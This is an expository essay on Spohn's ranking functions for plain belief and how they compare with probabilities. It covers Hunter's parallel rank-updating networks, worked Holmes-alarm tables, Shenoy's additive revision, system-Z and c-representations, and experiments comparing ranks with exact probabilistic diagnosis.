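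By a sixth law, if X is independent of Y given Z, and independent of Z given Y, then X is independent of Y and Z together. This can fail for probabilities when some combinations are impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z are three records of the same coin toss, and copying errors are impossible. Given either Y or Z, the other adds no information about X, so both conditions hold, yet X depends on Y and Z together. The sixth law always holds for Spohn's ranks because they are always finite and so never make a combination impossible.

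Another law holds for probabilities but not for ranks. If two things are independent both before and after we learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, they can't both depend on that answer. Suppose stormy and calm weather both have rank 0, and a false alarm at Holmes's house or his neighbour's has rank 1 in a storm and rank 2 in calm weather. The two alarms are independent given the weather. If we don't know the weather, each alarm has rank 1, and both together have rank 2, the lower of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The alarms are therefore also independent when we don't know the weather, although both depend on it.

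If a storm has probability 0.5 and each false alarm has probability 0.1 or 0.01 depending on the weather, both alarms would sound with probability 0.005, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. Taking the minimum rank hides this dependence because it keeps only the weather in which the alarms are more plausible.

Graphs are as useful for ranks as for probabilities. According to Spohn, Hunter proved in 1991 that for every graph drawn by Pearl's recipe, some ranking function has exactly the independencies that follow from the recipe's parent sets. Halpern's *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2001) places ranking networks and probabilistic networks in one general framework.

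### Hunter's networks

Hunter turned these independencies into a method for parallel updating in 1988. He starts from a singly connected influence diagram and gives each variable a small ranking function over itself and its parents. In his example, B and C are the parents of D, another link joins A to B, and a fourth joins E to C. The ranks of all five variables together are

κ(a, b, c, d, e) = κ(a, b) + κ(b, c, d) + κ(c, e) − κ(b) − κ(c)

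To see why, we start with κ(b, c, d). Given B, A is independent of the rest, so it adds κ(a | b), which is κ(a, b) − κ(b). In the same way, E adds κ(c, e) − κ(c). We subtract κ(b) and κ(c) because B and C each appear in two tables. If all the variables are yes-or-no, the three tables have 16 entries in total, while the full table has 32.

His first theorem concerns a single piece of evidence about some variable U. Take any other variable together with its parents. Because the graph is singly connected, every route from U to this group enters through the same member, Y. Writing q for the values of the other members and κ′ for the ranks after the update, the theorem is

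κ′(q, y) = κ(q | y) + κ′(y)

So a processor needs only the new ranks of Y to update its whole table. It gets these from its neighbour nearer U, which was updated the same way. The update spreads outwards from U along all branches at once. If no path connects U to the group, the processor's table doesn't change.

The second theorem ensures that the small tables can still be combined after the update. Once we know a variable's parents, its other ancestors remain irrelevant to it. Other independencies may disappear. For example, two independent causes may become dependent when we receive evidence of their shared effect.

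Hunter's paper omits the proofs for lack of space and offers them on request. The first is short enough to reconstruct. Revising U keeps every rank conditional on U fixed, and Y screens the rest of the group off from U, so

κ′(q, y, u) = κ(q | y) + κ(y | u) + κ′(u)

Taking the minimum over the values of U leaves κ(q | y) alone and turns the other two terms into κ′(y).

Hunter had implemented the system in Franz Lisp, and a C version was being tested for the BBN Butterfly, a parallel computer with shared memory.

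### Holmes's alarm in ranks

For Holmes's network, we can use the following ranks. Each is the power of ten in the probability used earlier, so 0.001 becomes 3.

| Possibility | Rank |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 2 |
| Earthquake | 3 |
| No alarm, given both causes | 2 |
| No alarm, given one cause | 1 |
| Alarm, given neither cause | 3 |
| No call, given an alarm | 1 |
| Call, given no alarm | 3 |
| No report, given an earthquake | 1 |
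| Report, given no earthquake | 4 |

Everything else has rank 0. In Hunter's scheme, the alarm's processor stores the joint ranks of the alarm and its two causes. For example, a burglary without an earthquake has rank 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 if it sets off the alarm and rank 3 if it doesn't.

Before the call, an alarm has rank 2 and no alarm has rank 0. The neighbour's call adds nothing to the rank of an alarm but 3 to the rank of no alarm, giving 2 and 3. One of the two must have rank 0, so we subtract 2 from both, which leaves 0 and 1. The net changes are −2 for an alarm and +1 for no alarm, and the processor adds them to the matching rows of its table.

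The radio report changes the table in the same way, through the ranks for the earthquake. On this evidence alone, the rank of an earthquake goes from 3 to 0 and the rank of no earthquake from 0 to 1, so the changes are −3 and +1. The processor adds these changes to the matching rows, then subtracts the smallest number in the table from every row. Hunter calls this subtraction s-normalisation.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm | Before | After the call | After the report as well |
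|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| yes | no | no | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1 | 4 |

After the call, the only row with rank 0 is the one where a burglary set off the alarm. The lowest-ranked row without a burglary has rank 1, so Holmes believes in a burglary with strength 1. After the report, the row with rank 0 is the one where an earthquake set off the alarm. The lowest-ranked row with a burglary has rank 2, so Holmes now disbelieves in a burglary with strength 2. The lowest-ranked row without an earthquake has rank 3, so he believes in an earthquake with strength 3.

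The next table gives his beliefs for each combination of evidence, with a minus sign for disbelief.

| Evidence | Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Report only | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Call only | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Call and report | −2 | +3 | +4 |

Ranks follow the same pattern as probabilities. The report alone doesn't change belief in a burglary, but after the call it lowers that belief by offering another explanation for the alarm. With ranks, belief in a burglary returns exactly to its original −2, whereas its probability ended slightly above where it began, at 0.0121 instead of 0.01. Whole-number ranks are too coarse to show this difference.

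The stored table can also allow for looting after earthquakes. Suppose an earthquake lowers the rank of a burglary from 2 to 1. The first two rows then start at 4 and 6 instead of 5 and 7. After the call and the report, Holmes disbelieves the burglary with strength 1 instead of 2.

### Evidence that arrives at different times

In general, each processor adds up the changes for its own variable and for each of its parents, and then normalises. It doesn't have to wait for all the evidence. If one report lowers a rank from 5 to 4 and a later one lowers it to 1, the processor can pass on −1 and then −3. Its neighbour adds −4 in total, as if both reports had arrived together.

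The change that a report produces can depend on what a processor has already received. If the call comes first, it changes the earthquake's ranks to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the report then changes them to 0 and 3. The report's changes are therefore −1 and +3, not the −3 and +1 used in the calculation above. Hunter shows that this makes no difference. The two pairs differ only by a constant, here 2, which normalisation removes.

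These results assume that Holmes is certain of each observation. To represent certainty, Hunter adds an infinite rank, which stays infinite whatever finite number we add or subtract. Once Holmes has heard the call, "no call" gets this rank. Spohn had excluded infinite ranks for anything logically possible because no later evidence could reduce them. Probability 1 was unsuitable for plain belief for the same reason. This does little harm if Holmes is certain only that his telephone rang, but entering "there was a burglary" as certain would be a serious mistake. Infinite ranks can also make the sixth law of independence fail, since the three records of a coin toss can then be perfect copies.

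Hunter handles uncertain evidence using Pearl's method of adding a dummy child to the variable the evidence concerns. The modeller chooses the child's ranks so that learning "yes" at the child, without any other evidence, would give the parent the intended new ranks. The updates can then run in parallel, as they do when observations are certain.

When the variables depend on each other, the reports together may not produce the intended ranks. Suppose two friends, X and Y, usually vote the same way, so disagreement has rank 2. One source reports with strength 1 that X will vote yes, and another reports with strength 3 that Y will vote no.

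| X | Y | Before | First report adds | Second report adds | Total | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is a belief of strength 1 that X will vote no. The second report outweighs the first because it was stronger and the friends usually agree. The belief that Y will vote no has strength 2 instead of 3.

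Hunter says his method suits reports from independent sources, which are virtual evidence. He warns that it would be wrong for soft evidence, where a single source stipulates both beliefs, because the only outcome with rank 0 would then have to be X voting yes and Y voting no.

### Revision as addition

When Spohn's rule is applied to dependent propositions one after another, the order can change the result, as it can with Jeffrey's rule for probabilities. Shenoy fixed this by changing the rule's input from the strength of belief that results from the evidence to what the evidence itself contributes. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, matches Spohn's rule with Jeffrey's and Shenoy's with Field's.

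Shenoy combines two ranking functions by adding them entry by entry and subtracting the smallest total. In his example, a man wakes with no opinion about the weather. He hears a radio announcer say that it is snowing and believes this with strength 1. Five minutes later he opens the curtains and sees wind blowing snow about on the ground, but none seems to be falling, so he now believes with strength 1 that it isn't snowing.

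| | At first | Radio adds | After the radio | Window adds | After the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Not snowing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

What he saw overcame the announcement and also produced a new belief, so it counts 2 against snow. Adding the two contributions in the opposite order gives the same final ranks. But if we apply Spohn's rule to the two resulting beliefs in reverse order, the man ends up believing that it is snowing. Shenoy points out that this reversed sequence has no meaning in the story, because the belief the man formed at the window already took the radio into account.

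The two rules also differ when a report repeats. If the announcer reads the same bulletin twice, Spohn's rule with a strength of 1 leaves the belief at 1 the second time. Addition raises it to 2, which would be right for two independent observers but counts one bulletin twice. Garber's objection to Field's rule therefore applies to addition too.

We can also build the initial beliefs by adding small tables. Suppose one table gives rank 1 to a Republican who is a pacifist, and another gives rank 2 to a Quaker who isn't. All other combinations in both tables have rank 0. Their sum is a ranking function over all combinations of the three traits. If we learn with strength 3 that a stranger is a Republican, we believe, each with strength 1, that he isn't a pacifist and that he isn't a Quaker. If we then learn with strength 3 that he is a Quaker after all, we believe with strength 1 that he is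 a pacifist, because the rule about Quakers is stronger.

### Why the same messages work

Hunter designed his procedure specifically for ranks. Shenoy showed that a general procedure for updating probabilities also works for ranks, with the following substitutions.

| Task | Probabilities | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Combine tables | multiply | add |
| Remove a variable | sum over its values | take the minimum over its values |
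| Condition | divide | subtract |
| Normalise | divide by the total | subtract the minimum |
| Message without evidence | all ones | all zeros |

The general procedure comes from Shenoy and Shafer (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, which they presented in 1988 at the same workshop as Hunter's and Spohn's papers. They assume only that there are tables of some kind, a way to combine them and a way to remove variables from them. In Shenoy's version for ranks, three axioms are enough for exact local computation:

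1. The order in which we combine tables makes no difference, and neither does their grouping.
2. The order in which we remove variables makes no difference.
3. If a variable appears in only one of two tables, we can remove it from that table before combining them.

The third axiom matters most, because it lets a processor summarise its own part of the graph without seeing the rest. It holds for probabilities because we can take a common factor out of a sum, and for ranks because we can take a common term out of a minimum, as in min(2 + 0, 2 + 3) = 2 + min(0, 3). The first two axioms are easy to check, because neither addition nor finding the smallest number in a table depends on order.

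Pearl's messages therefore have direct counterparts. After the call, the alarm receives a lambda message of 0 for "yes" and 3 for "no". For each combination of causes, its processor adds this message to the alarm's conditional ranks and takes the minimum, which gives 3 if neither cause is present and 0 otherwise. It then adds the earthquake's prior ranks of 3 and 0 and takes the minimum again:

min(3 + 0, 0 + 0) = 0 for a burglary

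min(3 + 0, 0 + 3) = 3 for no burglary

Adding the burglary's prior ranks of 2 and 0 gives 2 and 3, which normalise to 0 and 1. Holmes therefore believes in the burglary with strength 1, as in Hunter's scheme.

When the report arrives, the earthquake's message to the alarm changes to 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The two minimums become

min(0 + 0, 1 + 0) = 0 for a burglary

min(0 + 0, 1 + 3) = 0 for no burglary

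This message is flat, so the ranks for burglary return to their prior values. With probabilities, the same message still favoured a burglary by 1.2 to 1.

Shenoy and Shafer's procedure runs on join trees, so it extends exact rank updating to graphs with loops, which Hunter's networks exclude. In the example of the four houses round the pond, suppose each mismatch between next-door fences has rank 1 and the south fence is white. For each colouring of the east and west fences, the message from the southern group to the northern group is the number of those two fences that are green. The minimum total rank is 0 if the north fence is white, with all the fences white, and 2 if it is green, because the colour has to change once on each side of the pond. We therefore believe with strength 2 that the north fence is white. The tables are as large as they are for probabilities.

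Evidence is easier to withdraw with ranks than with probabilities. We can recover a report's contribution by subtracting the earlier ranks from the later ones, and then remove it without disturbing conclusions that rest on other evidence. Probabilities don't always allow this, because dividing out a report can end in 0 / 0. Shenoy's guarantee for ranks holds only when they are finite. If Holmes gives "no burglary" an infinite rank because he trusts a policeman completely, and the policeman later admits that he went to the wrong house, subtraction can't restore the earlier rank, so a program would need to have kept the original tables.

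## Choosing between ranks and probabilities

Holmes's ranks came from the powers of ten in his probabilities, so 0.001 became 3. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, treat ranks in general as orders of magnitude. A rank keeps only the position of a number's leading digit, while rounding to one digit would also keep the digit itself. Goldszmidt and Pearl write each probability as a power of a small number ε and suggest everyday words for the exponents.

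| Size of P(A) | Rank of A | In words |
|---|---|---|
| ε⁰ | 0 | A is possible |
| ε¹ | 1 | "not A" is believed |
| ε² | 2 | "not A" is strongly believed |
| ε³ | 3 | "not A" is very strongly believed |

The arithmetic of ranks follows from treating rank n as a probability of about εⁿ. Multiplying ε² by ε³ gives ε⁵, so ranks add where probabilities multiply. Adding ε³ to ε² hardly changes ε² if ε is tiny, so a sum of probabilities takes the lower of the two ranks. Spohn had already shown that the match is exact if ε is infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

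Real probabilities are not infinitesimal, so we have to choose an ordinary number for ε. The usual rule gives a probability p the rank k if εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ. The result can depend on whether we convert to ranks before or after updating. With ε = 0.1, converting Holmes's tables first and then entering the call gave a belief in a burglary of strength 1. If we update the probabilities first, "no burglary" ends at 0.249, which has rank 0, so Holmes should have no opinion about whether there was a burglary.

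The call could have come without a burglary in three main ways: an earthquake set off the alarm (probability 0.074), the alarm went off by itself (0.083), or the neighbour phoned although the alarm was silent (0.092). Each has a probability below 0.1 and a rank of 1, so the minimum rank is also 1, while the probabilities add up to 0.249.

### The best joint explanation

Taking the minimum of several ranks corresponds to keeping only the most probable case. Pearl did this with ordinary probabilities in 1987, in an algorithm that finds the most probable combination of values for all the variables. The messages travel as before, but each processor takes maximums instead of sums.

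His example is the circuit of three AND gates in which the first input, the third or both must have failed. Suppose the first fails with probability 0.45 and the third with probability 0.40.

| Explanation | Product | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first failed | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 | 0.403 |
| Only the third failed | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | 0.328 |
| Both failed | 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 | 0.269 |

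The third input works in the best explanation, but its overall probability of having failed is 0.328 + 0.269 = 0.597. The first input has failed with probability 0.672. A technician who picked the more probable state for each input separately would conclude that both had failed, which is the least probable of the three explanations.

The messages lead each processor to the right choice. If the first input has failed, the best explanation has the third working, with probability 0.60. If the first works, the third must have failed, which has probability 0.40. The first input's processor multiplies these values by its prior of (0.45, 0.55) and gets 0.27 for "failed" and 0.22 for "working". The third input's processor gets 0.22 for "failed" and 0.27 for "working". Each result is the unscaled probability of the best explanation that includes that answer, so the separate choices are consistent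 with each other.

If both inputs were equally likely to fail, the two answers at each processor would tie. If each processor broke its tie at random, the combined result could be that neither input had failed, which is impossible. To prevent this, Pearl has the processors store pointers that record which answers at neighbouring nodes belong to the same explanation.

The best explanation can also change abruptly. In Pearl's medical example, two diseases together best explain a patient's symptoms when a third disease has a prior probability below about 0.08. Above that, the third disease alone is the best explanation. The algorithm switches back at the same point if the prior falls again, but Pearl noted that people tend to cling to an interpretation they have already adopted.

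Replacing sums with maxima has the drawback that unobserved effects can influence their causes. Holmes's alarm, for example, sends the burglary the message (0.899, 0.998) before anyone has phoned, because the alarm's behavior is harder to predict during a burglary. With sums, this message would be flat. Maxima also let causes influence each other through an unobserved effect. Pearl remarked that nobody explaining a car accident brings up lung cancer merely because both can lead to death, so he proposed choosing in advance which variables to explain and summing over the others.

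Ranks do not have this side effect. Every row of a conditional rank table contains a zero, so the minimum rank over the values of an unobserved effect is zero, whatever values its causes take.

### Small chances that never add up

Suppose a machine has ten components that fail independently, and each failure has rank 1. "No fault" has rank 0. "At least one fault" has the lowest rank of any case with a fault, which is 1, so we believe with strength 1 that nothing is wrong. A thousand such components would give the same result. But if each of the ten components fails with probability 0.1, the probability of at least one fault is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651.

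The ranks correctly identify the best joint explanation. "No fault" has probability 0.349, while the probability that one particular component has failed and the other nine work is only 0.039. But the ranks are misleading when we want to decide whether to call a mechanic, because the probability of at least one fault is 0.651. With smaller failure probabilities, the same problem arises in larger systems. If each component fails with probability 0.01, it takes 69 components to make a fault more likely than not.

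Goldszmidt and Pearl admit that small probabilities do not accumulate in ranking functions. They think this is usually tolerable in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short, and a reasonable trade-off for keeping beliefs closed under deduction.

In their 1994 paper *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013) show that the length of a chain also matters. In a chain where each variable matches its parent with probability 0.8, learning that the first is true gives the second a probability of 0.8 but the sixth only 0.54. If we use ranks with ε = 0.2, a mismatch on any link has rank 1, so we believe that the sixth is true as firmly as we believe that the second is.

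Ranks can also stop accumulating evidence. Take a cause of rank 5 with many possible effects. An effect has rank 1 if the cause is absent, and its failure to appear has rank 1 if the cause is present. After four observed effects, we disbelieve that the next will appear. After five we have no opinion, and after six we believe it with strength 1. Further effects strengthen our belief in the cause but not in the next effect. (The paper puts the neutral point at six, but its formula gives five.)

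Ties in rank are common because a ranking function has few levels. With four possibilities, there are 15 propositions that could be true, which may have 15 different probabilities but at most four different ranks.

Converting probabilities to ranks can even reverse their order. *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) gives an example in which four possibilities have probabilities 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969. With ε = 0.2, their ranks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The last two together are more probable than the second (0.2507 against 0.2308), but they get a higher rank of disbelief (1 against 0).

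Giang and Shenoy propose another conversion, which goes through the possibilities from most to least probable and raises the rank by one whenever a possibility is more probable than all the remaining ones together. Here it gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. They prove that it never reverses the order of two propositions, and that no other conversion with this property always yields more levels.

The conversion often loses nearly all the information. For the ten components, only the state in which all ten have failed gets a positive rank. The conversion also requires the probability of every joint state, so we can't apply it to a network one small table at a time.

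Some decisions need more precision than ranks provide. After the call and the radio report, Holmes disbelieves the burglary with strength 2, which corresponds to a probability of at most 0.01. If a burglary would cost him 90 times as much as the trip home, he would stay at work based on the rank, but he should go home based on the exact probability of 0.0121.

### Two experiments with a car that won't start

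In 1994, two groups measured how much these losses matter in diagnosis. In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) used a network with nine named faults, such as a bad starter or an empty tank, and three leaks for causes the model leaves out. They created 116 cases with one to ten findings each, and compared exact updating with ranks obtained from the same tables.

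The score for exact updating was the probability it gave to the true fault. The rank program scored 1/n if the true fault was among the n faults tied for the lowest rank, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the two methods did almost equally well. The average score rose from about 0.15 with one finding to about 0.47 with all ten. The average number of tied faults fell from 7 to 1.21, so with enough evidence the ranks usually singled out one fault.

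The original faults were rare, with an average prior probability of 0.00036. Henrion and colleagues then made them more common. The methods remained almost indistinguishable up to an average of about 0.03, but at 0.089 the ranks did much worse. At that average, the most common fault had a prior of 0.231. With ε = 0.1, any prior above 0.1 becomes rank 0, so the rank program treated the presence and absence of such a fault as equally plausible before the first finding. This probably explains part of the drop.

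The cases also favoured ranks. For each fault, Henrion and colleagues set every finding to its most likely value, so no case contained a misleading symptom. A method that follows only the most probable case should do well on such data. The team tested only one simple network with few loops and wanted the comparison repeated on others.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared how ranks and probabilities ordered six possible faults in a car. They used eight cases in which the engine didn't start, varying the fuel gauge, the lights and the starter motor's response. With ε = 0.2, the orders agreed in all eight cases, provided one broke ties suitably. With ε = 0.02, the ranks put the wrong fault first in three cases. In one of these, where the gauge read empty and the lights were dead, the empty tank fell from first place to fourth.

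A smaller ε is closer to the theory but discards more information. With ε at 0.02, four rows of the engine's table gave rank 0 both to starting and to not starting, so they no longer favoured either outcome. The ranks and the exact probabilities agreed less well on strength of belief than on order. In four of the eight cases, the ranks supported the belief that the fuel pump was bad, while the exact probabilities, converted to ranks afterwards, supported no opinion.

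### Are ranks cheaper to compute?

Spohn expected ranks to be computationally simpler than probabilities. Each step is simpler, since adding small whole numbers is easier than multiplying decimals. But the tables are no smaller, and Henrion and colleagues report that updating ranks is NP-hard too and that the easier arithmetic reduces computation only modestly.

If we translate a logic puzzle into a network, as Cooper does, and give impossible combinations an infinite rank, the final "yes" has a finite rank exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A rank program therefore doesn't have to count the solutions, which exact probabilities would require, but it still has to determine whether one exists.

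Larger savings are possible when an expert supplies rules instead of tables. In Goldszmidt and Pearl's system-Z, a rule such as "birds fly" means that the lowest-ranked flying bird must rank below every bird that doesn't fly. Of the ranking functions that satisfy the rules, the system uses the one that gives every possibility the lowest rank it can have. From "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", it derives the same ranks that Hunter chose by hand: 0 for a typical flying bird, 1 for a penguin that doesn't fly and 2 for a penguin that does.

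The system first assigns priorities to the n rules, which takes on the order of n² logical tests, or n² × log n if the rules differ in strength. Each later query takes about log n tests, so a query on a hundred rules would need roughly seven. Each test checks whether certain conditions can all hold together. The procedure is therefore fast only if these tests are easy, as they are for Horn rules, which infer a single fact from a list of others.

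Shao, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Multivariate Ranking Functions with Min-Sum Networks*, store a ranking function as a network of minimum and addition steps. Computing exact answers then takes time proportional to the number of nodes. This helps if the network is small, but it doesn't limit how many nodes a ranking function may need.

### Networks built from rules

Hunter's processors store joint ranks for a variable and its parents. *Action Networks* (2013) uses conditional ranks instead, and the rank of a complete set of values is the sum of one entry per variable. This sum is the direct counterpart of the factorisation in a Bayesian network. Salem Benferhat and Karim Tabia also used conditional rank tables in their 2010 networks.

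Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner's *Decomposing Constraint Networks for Calculating c-Representations* (2024) points out that Benferhat and Tabia's rules must not form a cycle, so an expert could not say both "if a, then usually b" and "if b, then usually a". Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Christian Eichhorn also found semantic problems with the approach in 2015.

Eichhorn and Kern-Isberner's own 2014 networks avoid both difficulties. They divide the rules into overlapping groups according to the variables they mention and give each group its own ranking function. The groups must form a tree with the running intersection property, as in a join tree, and must agree on the variables they share. The local functions then combine into a global one that has them as its marginals. However, rules that share too many variables can't be divided.

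Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner divide the rules differently because they want a kind of ranking function called a c-representation. Each rule gets a penalty, and the rank of a possibility is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. The penalties must be large enough that every rule holds.

Adding "birds have wings" to the penguin rules shows the advantage. In system-Z, a penguin that doesn't fly has rank 1 with or without wings, because it already breaks one rule about birds and breaking another doesn't raise the rank, so we have no opinion about whether penguins have wings. In a c-representation, we can give each rule about birds a penalty of 1 and each rule about penguins a penalty of 2. A flightless penguin with wings has rank 1 and one without wings has rank 2, so we believe that penguins have wings.

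The penalty for "birds fly" only has to be positive, so a program can choose it first. The penalties for the two penguin rules depend on that value and on each other, so the program passes the value on and then solves for both together. A constraint network organises the calculation into such groups for any consistent set of rules. Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner prove that whatever solution a program picks for one group, it can always complete the rest, and that it can find every c-representation this way. To check whether a conclusion holds in all c-representations, the program needs only the groups that bear on that conclusion.

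In Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner's main example, five rules about three variables can't be separated by variable, but the constraint network splits them into four overlapping groups. The running time depends mainly on the largest set of penalties that the program has to solve for together. Solving for these penalties is a form of integer programming, which is NP-hard in general, and they had not yet tried the method on rules from real applications. Unlike Hunter's messages, theirs build the ranking function, and entering evidence is a separate step.

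### Leaving irrelevant beliefs alone

Researchers were late to apply conditional independence to all-or-nothing belief revision. In *Using Conditional Independence for Belief Revision* (2022), Lynn, Delgrande and Peppas give the example of someone who believes that refrigerators need power, that wind turbines supply it and that wind turbines kill birds. Earlier theories guaranteed that a belief would stay the same only if it had no connection to the news, so a report about birds could change beliefs about refrigerators. Lynn and colleagues let a modeller specify that birds and refrigerators are connected only through turbines. News about birds must then leave beliefs about refrigerators and turbines unchanged. They prove that this requirement is compatible with the standard postulates for belief revision.

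That requirement is stricter than message passing, in which news about birds could legitimately change a belief about turbines and, through it, a belief about refrigerators. In *Conditional Independence for Iterated Belief Revision* (2022), Kern-Isberner, Heyninck and Beierle instead require that an independence survive a revision whenever the news is compatible with that independence. They show that ranks can meet this condition through a series of revisions. For an ordering of possibilities without ranks, they could prove only some of the usual laws of independence, one in a weakened form.

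They also build such ranking functions from two tables that agree on their shared variables, using the same formula as Hunter.

In *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025), "parallel" means accepting several sentences at once, not computing on several processors. Its subject is still close to Hunter's. In a standard example, someone with no opinion about a circuit learns that its adder and multiplier both work, then learns that the multiplier is broken. She should still believe that the adder works.

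With ranks, the result depends on how we enter the first report. If we treat "both work" as one sentence of strength 1, the three other states all get rank 1. If we then learn that the multiplier is broken, we have no opinion about whether the adder works. If we instead enter a separate report for each part and add the ranks, as Shenoy does, a broken multiplier alone has rank 1 and two broken parts have rank 2, so we still believe the adder works. Chandler and Booth look for a method that gives this result by combining orderings, without numbers.

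### Belief as such, or belief from probability

Spohn offers ranks as a theory of plain belief, not as a simpler substitute for probabilities. His main complaint about rival theories is that they lack a complete rule for changing beliefs. The economist G. L. S. Shackle, for example, had measured "potential surprise" with the same rules for "not" and "or" that ranks follow, but never properly defined surprise given a condition. Spohn also sees a use for ranks in a theory of deterministic causes, because theories of probabilistic causation rest largely on conditional independence, which ranks have too.

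Wolfgang Spohn conceded in 1988 that he saw no reasonable way to handle statistical data with ranks, because relative frequencies are so closely tied to probabilities. His later overview, *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, describes ranks and probabilities as complementary.

A probabilist can reply that we don't need a second set of numbers, because we can define plain belief from probabilities. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) defines a person's beliefs about a question by collecting its answers from the most probable down, always including ties, until their total probability reaches a threshold. She believes that the true answer is among them. Her beliefs are closed under conjunction, she can give them up, and each has a probability at or above the threshold. In a fair lottery all the tickets tie, so she has no opinion about whether her own will win, as with ranks.

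With a threshold of 0.9, someone who asks which of the ten components have failed will believe that at most two have (probability 0.93), but not that none has. Her beliefs depend on the question, however. If she asks about one component at a time, she believes each time that it works, but she can't combine the ten answers without returning to the lottery problem.

Some familiar principles of revision also fail. Suppose four suspects have probabilities 0.88, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 of being guilty. With the same threshold, a detective believes that the first or the second is guilty. If she then learns that the first is innocent, the probabilities of the others become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, and she can't rule out any of the three. She loses her belief that the first or the second is guilty, although the news was compatible with everything she believed.

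Spohn's rule does not allow this. Someone who believes that the first or the second suspect did it, and has no view about which, must conclude that it was the second once the first is acquitted. The probabilist seems to me to handle this example better, because it still isn't safe to conclude that a suspect who started at 0.05 is guilty. A defender of ranks can answer that the detective should have believed from the start that the first suspect was guilty, as she would have under the usual conversion with ε = 0.1. After his acquittal, she would then also have no opinion about the other three.

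*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies a more cautious definition, on which a person believes only what follows from a proposition whose probability stays above the threshold whatever compatible evidence arrives. With a threshold of one half, each possibility in such a proposition must be more probable than all the possibilities outside it combined. Giang and Shenoy's conversion raises the rank under this same condition, so its rank-0 possibilities are exactly the ones she considers open. For the ten components, she would believe only that not all of them have failed.

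Both definitions require probabilities. An expert who can say only that one fault is much rarer than another can supply ranks, but would have to invent probabilities to use either definition. For the ten components, failure records would provide the probabilities, and using them would avoid the mistaken belief that nothing is wrong.
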